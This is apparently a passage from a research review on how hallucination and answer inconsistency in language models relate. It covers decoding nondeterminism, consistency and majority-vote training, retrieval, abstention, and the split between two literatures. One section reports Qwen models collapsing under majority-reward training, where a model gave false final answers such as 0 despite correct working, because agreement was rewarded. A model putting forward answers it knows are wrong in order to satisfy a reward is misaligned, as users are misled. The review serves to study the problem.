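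If a model favors one position among multiple-choice options, the resulting errors are stable while the order stays fixed but unstable when the options are shuffled. Calderon and colleagues shuffled them on every attempt. Option order accounted for part of GPT-4.1's apparent consistency on GPQA-Diamond.

Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one ranks higher, and all the later text may then differ. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab on why this affects commercial services. A service processes many users' requests in batches, and the calculations for one request can change with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is.

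*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, accuracy and response length varied. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware changed the output. They also tried a less demanding remedy than using 32 bits throughout, repeating only the last step of the calculation in 32 bits, and only when the leading tokens were nearly tied. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points and slowed the model by about 4%. It did not help with batches of eight or more requests.

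For a short factual answer, rounding matters only if the model is almost evenly split between two replies, so it exposes uncertainty that already existed. But a long chain of reasoning contains many near ties between words that make little difference in themselves, and any of them could send the reasoning down another path. Rounding also complicates studies of how rewording a question changes the answer. If such a study uses greedy decoding on a commercial service, it should also repeat the original question unchanged, since some of the changes it attributes to wording may be due to rounding.

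### One cause or several

The best candidate for a common cause of hallucination and inconsistency is a lack of knowledge combined with pressure to answer. In a calibrated model, this combination produces false answers that vary from one attempt to the next. It could also explain many of the errors that models repeat, if these began as varied guesses and later training made one guess much more likely. The Qwen2.5 results show something like this on questions the base models could hardly ever answer. On this view, repeated errors are not evidence of a separate cause, and supplying the missing fact would remove both the false answers and the inconsistency. Researchers could test this by comparing a chat model with its own base model, which should give many different answers where the chat model repeats a false one.

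However, ignorance alone doesn't determine whether a model is consistent. A model that guesses random birthdays and one that always says 15 June are equally ignorant, and temperature or training can make the first behave more like the second. Other stable errors don't start as guesses. A model may have learned a myth from its training text, or it may usually answer BMW even though its internal states point to Volvo. Coherence doesn't bring a model closer to the truth either. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model with a perfectly coherent picture of a world in which every country is at the North Pole.

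Ignorance is also a less plausible common cause in newer models. If GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, most of their failures on those facts must come from poor access to what they have stored. Poor access could be a shared cause, since it can make an answer change with the wording of the question or keep the right answer from ever appearing. But we could not predict from it which of the two will happen on a given question.

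## What happens to one measure when the other is improved

If hallucination and inconsistency are one failure, reducing either should reduce the other. It follows arithmetically that an accurate model must also be fairly consistent, but it is an open question whether making a model's answers agree also makes them true.

### Training answers to match

Elazar and colleagues, who built the ParaRel benchmark, also tried to make BERT-base more consistent. They compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the possible answers under each pair of wordings, and trained it to reduce the difference. This objective doesn't depend on which answer is right, so they combined it with BERT's ordinary training, predicting hidden words, on sentences built from the same patterns. They trained on three relations, such as the network that first broadcast a show, and tested on 25 others.

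| Extra training | Consistency | Accuracy | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Word prediction only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Word prediction and matching | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Matching only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

The combined training improved both measures, but word prediction alone produced most of the gain in accuracy. Adding the matching target raised consistency by another 3.1 points and accuracy by only 0.5 points.

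Training BERT only to match its answers across wordings raised consistency far more, but accuracy fell below the 24.4% that a program would get by always giving each relation's most common answer. This can happen because the training only minimizes the difference between BERT's answers to two wordings, which is zero both when the answers are right and when BERT gives the same answer to everything.

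Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned three newer models to restate a multiple-choice question, reword it and check that the new wording leads to the same option. Each test question had three wordings, with the options in several orders. Choi calculated a model's accuracy under each wording of a question and took the standard deviation of the three figures, so a smaller deviation means a more consistent model. The table shows the average of these deviations, converted from Choi's logarithmic score into percentage points.

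| Model and subject | Spread before | Spread after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 22.0 | 16.2 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 26.4 | 20.1 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 15.8 | 13.8 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 15.1 | 16.3 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 13.9 | 13.2 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
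| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 4.5 | 3.5 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Both measures improved in four of the six cases. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent and less accurate, while Mistral did the opposite. Mistral's result may come from how consistency is measured, since a model that is wrong under all three wordings has a spread of zero. A weak model that starts to get some questions right can therefore look less consistent.

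Llama's gains in consistency, the largest in the table, are probably inflated. Choi kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in every option order under only one or two of the three wordings. When questions are chosen because a model answered them inconsistently, almost any later change to the model will make it look more consistent.

*Hallucination-R1* describes a small model that learns to reword questions in ways that cause wrong answers. It also reports the effects of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on such rewordings, paired with the right answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on questions from SimpleQuestions and tested it on both SimpleQuestions and PopQA, with eight new rewordings per question. These are the results for rewordings by DeepSeek-V3.

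| | SimpleQuestions before | SimpleQuestions after | PopQA before | PopQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 21.6% | 26.3% | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| Right on every rewording | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Right on at least one rewording | 42.0% | 36.0% | 26.5% | 24.5% |

The share of SimpleQuestions items that Qwen3-8B got right every time tripled, while average accuracy rose by less than five points. The researchers conclude that the model mainly became steadier on questions it could already answer, rather than learning new facts. The last row supports this conclusion, since the share of SimpleQuestions items on which no rewording drew the right answer rose from 58% to 64%. Training seems to have made the model settle on one answer per question, which helps if the right answer was already its most common one and hurts if the right answer came up only occasionally. The figures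 don't show whether the wrong answers to the questions it never got right also became more alike.

The baseline is the model before any fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from training on the right answers rather than from the rewordings.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Several training methods from 2025 reward only agreement among a model's answers, so they don't need an answer key. They sample many answers to a question, find the most common one, and give a reward of 1 to every response that matches it and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded responses more likely.

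For a single question considered on its own, a model that answers X 60% of the time, Y 20% and Z 20% is rewarded for X until it gives no other answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states as a proposition that the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The model ends up always giving the answer that a majority vote would have picked at the start, so on this account training could never make it more accurate than that vote.

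Training a model to agree with its own majority vote can also make it more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites results for TTRL, a 2025 method of this kind, on the MATH-500 problems. The majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% after. After training, even the model's single answers were more accurate on average than the earlier vote. Training on some problems must therefore have helped with others.

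In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed the same model for longer. They drew 32 answers per problem and tested the model on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on. Its accuracy peaked at about double its starting level with each of three training collections, and with two of them the peak matched the one from training with an answer key.

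On the third collection, 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level eventually reached by training with the answer key, and then collapsed. Agreement among the model's answers, which the training was meant to increase, jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. It also collapsed when the researchers trained it on one of the other collections for more than two passes. The researchers recommend stopping early, but choosing when to stop requires a small set of problems with known answers.

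*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows such a collapse in two responses from Qwen2.5-3B, which had trained on science questions. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the other asked for the top speed of a wheel. The model's working reached the right mass for the first, 68.4 grams, and the right expression for the second, but its final answer to both was 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every sample gave the same answer. The model could work out the answers, and its false statements came from training that rewarded agreement.

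### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

Wilson and colleagues explain why these methods work even when many of the majority answers are wrong. A training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. They measured that a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, they estimate that the combined update made right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

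This works only if the wrong rewards push in unrelated directions and cancel out. Wilson and colleagues tested that condition by corrupting the answer key's rewards for responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that penalized long correct responses and rewarded short incorrect ones cut it to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 30%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

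They infer that majority rewards should fail where many errors have something in common, as with widespread misconceptions, but their training runs covered only mathematics. The method may also work less well for facts, because skill in algebra carries over from one problem to the next, while learning one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. If the majority names the wrong date, training on the other questions in the batch does little to correct it.

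The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems, rewarding one for matching the majority answer and the other for matching the answer key. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 after 20 steps, in percentage points.

| Reward | Accuracy of a single answer | Accuracy of a vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the majority | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| Matching the answer key | +26.2 | +9.9 |

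The majority reward produced nine tenths of the gain in single answers but only about a quarter of the gain in the vote. It mostly trained the model to give its existing most common answer more often, and a user could have gotten that answer without training by taking a vote. But training also corrected some majority answers: the original model's majority was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems, and 13 of those became right, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

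These runs also test whether training for accuracy raises agreement. On the training problems, agreement rose almost as fast in the copy that learned from the answer key as in the copy that learned from agreement. The gap between accuracy and agreement with the most common answer stayed at 9 or 10 points under the answer key, but widened from 9 points to 15 under the majority reward. Under that reward, agreement on wrong answers was therefore growing while accuracy was still rising.

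Twenty steps are too few to show whether this model would have collapsed. The run used 256 problems per step, about 5,100 in total. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, and their DAPO run had covered between 6,400 and 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked.

### Asking the model to reword the question first

Changing the prompt can also alter how often a model is right, without any training. Faghih and colleagues reasoned that if a model gets a fact right under only some wordings, seeing several wordings at once might help it. They prompted models to paraphrase the question in several ways, use the paraphrases to understand what the user wants, and then give one answer or say that they don't know. They tested this on part of SimpleQA with seven models. The last column of the table uses the net score from AA-Omniscience, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

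| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | −30.3 → −55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | −10.6 → −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | −4.6 → −0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | −35.2 → −48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | −2.7 → −8.8 |
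| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | −1.9 → −20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | −45.6 → −72.3 |

Faghih and colleagues count the change as an improvement for six of the seven models because they gave more right answers. But it did not reduce hallucination in five of those six. GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstentions fell by 32 percentage points, and it gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra right one. The share of its attempted answers that were right fell from 19% to 15%.

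GPT-4o was the only model counted as getting worse, but it gave fewer false answers. It declined to answer more often, and the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 45% to 49%. Only GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers without giving many more wrong ones, and its gain in correct answers was small.

The researchers did not measure whether the new prompt also made answers more consistent, so the experiment provides no direct evidence of how hallucination and inconsistency are related. It does show that the choice of measure for truth can reverse a conclusion. Two studies could disagree about whether more consistent models are more truthful if one measured accuracy and the other measured the rate of false statements.

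### Supplying documents

Giving a model relevant documents directly addresses missing knowledge. Ganesh and colleagues, who sort answers into stable truths, stable errors and randomness, added a search step to their 16 open models on two benchmarks built from Wikipedia. For each of a question's ten wordings, the software searched Wikipedia by matching words and added the results to the prompt.

Many questions became stable truths. Among the remaining errors, more questions moved from stable error to randomness than the other way. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this shift to the search step, where rewording a question can retrieve a different document.

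Two of their examples with Llama 3 8B Instruct show that losing consistency can be good or bad. One was about a bar owner named Tarracino. Without documents, the model usually chose an answer saying that he retired in 1992, and its agreement rate across wordings was 0.82. The right year was 1989, and for some wordings, a retrieved document gave it. The model switched to the right answer for those wordings but kept its old answer for the others, so its agreement rate fell to 0.45 even though it was right more often.

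The other example was a vague passage about a boxer. The model had usually chosen the right answer from memory, again with an agreement rate of 0.82. The passage contained so little to search for that different wordings retrieved unrelated documents, some of which led the model to wrong answers. The agreement rate fell to 0.49, and this time accuracy fell too.

The wider evidence supports this explanation well on Wiki-FACTOR but poorly on FEVER. On Wiki-FACTOR, at least two wordings retrieved different documents for 73% of the questions that Llama 3 8B Instruct answered unstably, compared with 27% of its stable truths and 45% of its stable errors. On FEVER, the figures were 93% for unstable answers, 88% for stable truths and 90% for stable errors. Rewording changed the retrieved documents for nearly every FEVER question, including those the model answered the same way every time, so it can't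 explain much of the difference between stable and unstable answers. For Bloom 3B and OPT 13B, the unstable questions on FEVER had the lowest figure of the three groups.

### Training a model to abstain

Kalai and colleagues trace much hallucination to tests that reward guessing, so training models to abstain is an obvious response. A model that declines instead of guessing states fewer falsehoods, but the effect on its consistency depends on how it guessed before.

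Suppose the model that guesses birthdays at random and the one that always says 15 June are both trained to abstain on half of their attempts. Each then states half as many falsehoods. If "I don't know" counts as an answer, the random guesser's agreement rate rises from almost zero to about 0.25, and the other model's falls from 1 to 0.5. If researchers leave out abstentions, neither rate changes. The same reduction in hallucination can therefore come with higher, lower or unchanged consistency.

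Training could also teach a model to abstain when its answers to a question disagree. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and consistently, gives varying wrong answers to 30, and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the other 20. If it learns to decline the 30, its wrong answers fall from 50 to 20 and all the answers it still gives are consistent. Resampling cannot find the remaining errors, because the model repeats them. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why an experiment on abstention has to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

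### Which way each measure moved

The table collects the measured results. "Truth" means accuracy unless it says otherwise.

| Intervention | Models | Consistency | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers across wordings, with word prediction | BERT-base | Up | Up slightly |
| Matching answers only | BERT-base | Up sharply | Down sharply |
| Checking a paraphrase before answering | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B | Up in five of six cases | Up in five of six cases |
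| Training on difficult rewordings with right answers | Qwen3-8B | Up | Up |
| Rewarding right answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Up | Up |
| Rewarding the majority answer, 20 steps | Qwen3-4B-Base | Up | Up |
| Rewarding the majority answer, past the peak on DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Up sharply | Down sharply |
| Writing paraphrases before answering | Seven models, including GPT-4.1 | Not measured | More right answers in six, more wrong answers in six |
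| Supplying documents | 16 open models | Up for some questions, down for others | Up |

Consistency and accuracy usually rose together when the training included correct answers or ordinary text. When models were trained only for consistency, it could keep rising while accuracy collapsed. Consistency is therefore not enough to make a model truthful.

A model that answers 0 to every science question is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, because it has broken down and its errors need not resemble those of a working chatbot. The early stage of majority-reward training is more informative, because the model was still improving and most of its gain came from repeating answers it already favored. This training removes errors that come from random variation and tends to entrench the errors the model favors.

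None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026. The methods that reward agreement have worked best in mathematics, where practice on one problem can help with another. Those results give little reason to assume that the methods would make a current model more truthful about unrelated facts.

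## How separate the two literatures are, and why

Research on hallucination and research on inconsistency are largely separate in their definitions, benchmarks and published scores, but not in detection, where researchers have for years used inconsistency to find hallucinations. Researchers who study hallucination compare a model's answers with the truth, while those who study consistency compare the answers with each other. Most measure only one of the two problems, though those who train a model to be consistent and then count its mistakes have to measure both.

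### What two surveys have in common

The reference lists of survey papers give a rough idea of how much researchers in two fields read each other's work. Huang and colleagues' survey of hallucination lists 395 references, a few of them duplicates, and Novikova and colleagues' survey of consistency lists 57 different works. Only four works appear on both lists when they are matched by author and title and a preprint is treated as the same work as its published version. That is 7% of the shorter list and 1% of the longer one.

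The surveys use all four papers differently. Only SelfCheckGPT compares a model's answers to find false ones. Another paper studies the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails when asked about the same fact starting from B. A third checks summaries by asking questions about them, and the fourth is about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning.

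| Work | Role in the hallucination survey | Role in the consistency survey |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | A detector of false statements | An example of "informational consistency", a term its authors did not define |
| Reversal curse | A reasoning failure that leads to hallucination | A study of consistency in question answering |
| Questions about summaries | A measure of faithfulness to a source | An example of "factual consistency" |
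| Chain-of-thought prompting | A way to make reasoning more reliable | A way to make the reasoning and the final answer agree |

Publication dates don't explain the small overlap. Huang and colleagues cite work as recent as October 2024, and only two of the 57 works in the consistency survey date from 2025. Novikova and colleagues mention a 2020 paper on summarization by Maynez and others but leave it out of their reference list. Counting it would raise the overlap to five.

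Some of the omissions are surprising. Mündler and colleagues' paper on self-contradiction has "hallucinations" in its title, but only the consistency survey cites it. Only the hallucination survey cites the 2023 paper on SAC³, whose title describes hallucination detection through "cross-check consistency", and it lists the method among the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues also leave out ParaRel, semantic entropy and the TruthfulQA studies by Raj and colleagues.

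The same people sometimes work on both subjects. The five people who wrote SAC³ also worked on a method for evaluating consistency, which Novikova and colleagues cite. Each survey cites only one of two papers by Yukun Zhao and eight co-authors, one on detecting what a model doesn't know and the other on training a model to be consistent. A count of shared works therefore makes the researchers look further apart than they are.

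Each survey also gives the other subject little space. Novikova and colleagues use the word "hallucination" three times in their main text. Huang and colleagues' survey runs to about 34 pages before the references, and most of its discussion of repeated sampling is in one bullet point. They often write about "inconsistency", but they mean conflicts with the user's instructions, with a supplied text, or between the steps of one answer, all of which a reader can find without asking the model a second time.

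Two surveys are a small sample, and it is hard to judge how low 7% is without a similar count for two surveys of the same subject. The omission of papers that clearly concern both subjects is better evidence of a gap than the percentage.

### Different definitions and different benchmarks

Writers disagree about whether to classify the two faults separately. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, divides the failures of software built on language models into fifteen types, with separate entries for hallucination and "logical inconsistency and self-contradiction." Vinay separates them because the main flaw in the second is an unstable picture of the world rather than a factual error.

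These classes overlap more than they appear to in the list. If a software agent reports that a payment went through and later reports that the same payment failed, at least one report is false, so the contradiction is a sign of a hallucination. Vinay also considers contradictions with earlier parts of a conversation, or between agents working together. The paper's introductory sections describe how answers vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt, but none of the fifteen types specifically covers that variation.

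Novikova and colleagues come close to the opposite position. They note that other researchers often use "hallucination" to mean factual inconsistency, and suggest in a footnote that factual consistency could mean that a model's output does not contradict true statements. By that definition, every false answer is inconsistent, even if the model gives the same answer every time.

Vinay and Novikova et al. describe different relations, one between a model's statements and the other between a statement and the facts. Their disagreement therefore gives no evidence about whether a model that gets a question wrong will also change its answer when asked again.

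The separation is clearer in the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tabulate 17 hallucination benchmarks, which use measures such as accuracy, human ratings and AUROC, but none uses an agreement rate. For consistency, Novikova and colleagues found no public benchmark that covered every kind of consistency across a range of tasks. Most researchers had built their own test sets, and some had not shared them, so even two consistency studies could be hard to compare.

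### Detection is the exception

SelfCheckGPT is one of several hallucination detectors that look for disagreement. Huang and colleagues describe two others from 2023. Agrawal and others borrowed from investigative interviews, asking a model indirect, open-ended questions instead of asking it to confirm its claim. A model that has invented a book, for instance, may name a different author each time it is asked. Cohen and others borrowed from courtroom cross-examination, having one language model question another over several turns to try to draw out conflicting claims.

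Consistency can also help decide when a model needs outside information. A 2023 method by Ruochen Zhao and others finds chains of reasoning that agree less than average, writes questions to check the reasoning, retrieves relevant information and corrects the text.

Researchers linked uncertainty to hallucination before today's chatbots existed. Xiao and Wang reported in 2021 that programs that turn data into text were more likely to hallucinate when their predictions were more uncertain. They estimated the uncertainty from an ensemble, a set of separately trained copies of the same network. Guerreiro and others later ran a translation system repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and treated variation between its translations as a sign of possible hallucination. Huang and colleagues cite both methods as ways to detect faithfulness errors.

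The two fields still take different things for granted. Huang and colleagues write that these detectors rest on the premise that hallucination is tied to a model's uncertainty. In their survey, Novikova and colleagues list the relation between consistency and factuality among the questions researchers still need to investigate. One of them, Subhabrata Majumdar, had already worked on both studies by Raj and colleagues that reported no correlation between accuracy and consistency on TruthfulQA. The survey cites those studies for their definition and measures of consistency.

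### Where each line of research began

The word "hallucination" comes from medicine and psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. According to Huang and colleagues, text-generation researchers adopted it for output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a supplied source. They cite papers from 2020 that use it for summarization and translation. In both tasks, a person can judge one output by comparing it with the source, and a second output adds nothing to that judgment.

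Chat models often answer without any source text, so Huang and colleagues widened the definition of hallucination to include conflicts with real-world facts, which they consider the main form in these models. Testing for this form means comparing an answer with facts about the world instead of a document, but it still requires only one answer.

Research on consistency has more to do with logic, and a model can be logically consistent but still wrong about the world. One of the earliest works that Novikova and colleagues review, a 2019 study by Tao Li and others, examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It tested whether their judgments obeyed rules such as transitivity: if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X should imply Z. Asai and Hajishirzi applied similar rules to question answering in 2020.

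In 2021, Elazar and colleagues brought research on consistency closer to the study of factual accuracy with ParaRel. They tested fill-in-the-blank models, which are the focus of about a quarter of the studies in the consistency survey, while the hallucination survey mostly covers models that generate text.

The two literatures do have a common origin. In 2019, Petroni and others asked whether language models could serve as knowledge bases, and ParaRel is based on the same idea. Ganesh and colleagues now cite the 2019 paper as an example of a hallucination benchmark.

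Research on prompt sensitivity has a third origin, in few-shot prompting, where a prompt contains a few worked examples before the real question. Researchers found that small changes, such as reordering the examples, could affect a model's performance. Ganesh and colleagues point out that this work mostly treats the prompt as something to adjust for higher accuracy. Researchers tried many prompts mainly to find which one scored best, not to see which answers changed.

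### Why the separation lasted

These origins are well documented, and they explain why the definitions differ. The claim that they also kept the fields apart later is only an inference. Detection research is evidence against that inference, because hallucination researchers began comparing repeated outputs as soon as they found a use for them.

Confusing vocabulary may have made the gap harder to notice. Novikova and colleagues complain that researchers invent their own definitions of consistency, use very broad ones or give none. Ganesh and colleagues, citing Venkit and others (2024), observe that researchers also use "hallucination" loosely, for any false or nonsensical output, whether the model repeats the error or produces it at random. Researchers who call both kinds of error hallucination have little reason to count them separately. However, nobody has shown that this confusion caused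 researchers to overlook each other's work.

Hallucination benchmarks need an answer key, while consistency tests need only the model's own answers. This difference is also documented, but it only weakly explains why the two literatures are separate. Researchers often build consistency tests by rewording questions from an existing benchmark, so they already have the right answers, as Raj and colleagues did with TruthfulQA's. Resampling became attractive for detecting hallucinations because ordinary use has no answer key, so the difference also helped bring the two fields together in detection.

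Consistency researchers may also have cared less about truth because they had other aims, though this is my inference from the range of topics in Novikova and colleagues' survey. The survey covers moral consistency, for which there may be no agreed correct answers. It also describes some benefits of inconsistency, which can make a model's writing more varied and prompt users to check what they read.

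Vinay observes that many benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of questions without repeating the runs, altering the prompts or testing again later. This mostly describes the separation and doesn't explain why benchmark authors ask each question only once, with one prompt. One likely reason is that, as Novikova and colleagues note, testing many responses and wordings takes a lot of computation.

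### Steady averages

Ganesh and colleagues offer a more specific reason. They argue that some hallucination benchmark papers did test other prompts, but didn't examine individual questions because overall accuracy hardly changed. Their examples are TruthfulQA, Med-HALT and the Hallucinations Leaderboard, which combines several benchmarks.

The TruthfulQA paper mostly fits this account. Lin and colleagues reported that overall scores stayed steady when they reworded the questions, but they did not count how many answers stayed the same. The evidence for Med-HALT and the leaderboard comes from Ganesh and colleagues' description of those papers.

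Jackson and colleagues gave a steady average as a reason for asking each AA-Omniscience question only once. The teams behind the three earlier benchmarks may have had the same reason, but this is still an inference.

If this was their reasoning, it was a mistake, because a long test can have a steady average even when the answers are random. Suppose a model has a 29% chance of getting each question right and makes a fresh, independent guess every time. On n questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy is

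√(0.29 × 0.71 / n).

Med-HALT has 4,916 questions, according to Huang and colleagues. On a test of that length, the standard deviation of the score would be only about 0.65 percentage points, even if the model's answers had no stability at all.

The real figures are similar. In Ganesh and colleagues' tests, GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, averaged 29.0% on Med-HALT across different orders of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points. But it changed its answer at least once on 52% of the questions.

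The average can even be misleading about which benchmark produces steadier answers. On TruthfulQA, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.26 points, about three times as large as on Med-HALT, but the model changed its answer on only 23% of the questions, less than half the share on Med-HALT. This is partly because TruthfulQA is shorter, at 817 questions, so chance affects its average more. The changes to the prompts also differed, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable.

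This account explains why researchers who built hallucination benchmarks paid little attention to consistency, but not why consistency researchers paid little attention to truth. Despite TruthfulQA's steady average, Raj and colleagues compared individual answers to its reworded questions the following year.

Cost and average scores that change little between runs seem to me the best explanations for the gap in benchmarks, because both give researchers a practical reason to ask each question only once. The two literatures' different origins better explain the gap in definitions.

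### How far the fields have come together

In their own study, Ganesh and colleagues clearly try to join the two subjects. They took the idea from research on "predictive multiplicity", in which models are equally accurate overall but give different results for individual cases. For instance, two credit-scoring models could make the same number of mistakes but reject different applicants. Ganesh and colleagues treat different prompts for one language model like these separate models.

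One of their examples is a Med-HALT question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and joint pain, and is being tested for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-trained version both got the question wrong, so an ordinary benchmark would score them the same. But when the researchers shuffled the options, the base model changed its answer, while the instruction-trained version kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

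Ganesh and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers and repeated errors do different kinds of harm. Inconsistent answers undermine trust and let people pick whichever reply suits them, while repeated errors spread misinformation and need different remedies, such as outside fact-checking or better training data.

The distinction between a model that repeats a wrong answer and one that gives it only sometimes matters most to someone who sees many answers, such as a developer or a regulator. A patient who asks once and is told the wrong drug faces the same danger from either model. The unstable model may give that answer to fewer patients, but the others still have no assurance that their answers are right.

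They also argue that it makes little difference to users whether an unstable answer comes from a guess or from a fact the model retrieves unreliably. That is reasonable for measuring harm but less helpful for fixing the fault, because a missing fact and poor access to a stored fact may need different remedies.

Faghih et al., Kousar et al., Kelly et al. and Full Fact also combined the two subjects in 2026, but a handful of studies can't show how common this has become.

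Researchers have not settled on shared terms. Ganesh and colleagues' "prompt-agnostic error" is close to Tan and colleagues' "self-consistent error", although Ganesh's team changed the prompt and Tan's team repeated it. Ganesh and colleagues use "randomness" for answers that vary, partly to avoid "confabulation", which they think makes models sound too human. Other researchers still use "confabulation", in at least two different senses. A search for any one of these terms will miss relevant work.

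Free-text answers make hallucination and inconsistency harder to study together. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether two answers match. For free text, they would have needed a judge, commonly a second language model, and its mistakes would have been hard to separate from those of the model they were testing. Faghih and colleagues did use language models as judges, but on factual questions they compared only the labels, so two different wrong answers counted as consistent.

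Published rankings have changed less than the research. In December 2026, the AA-Omniscience table still had no figure for how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again.
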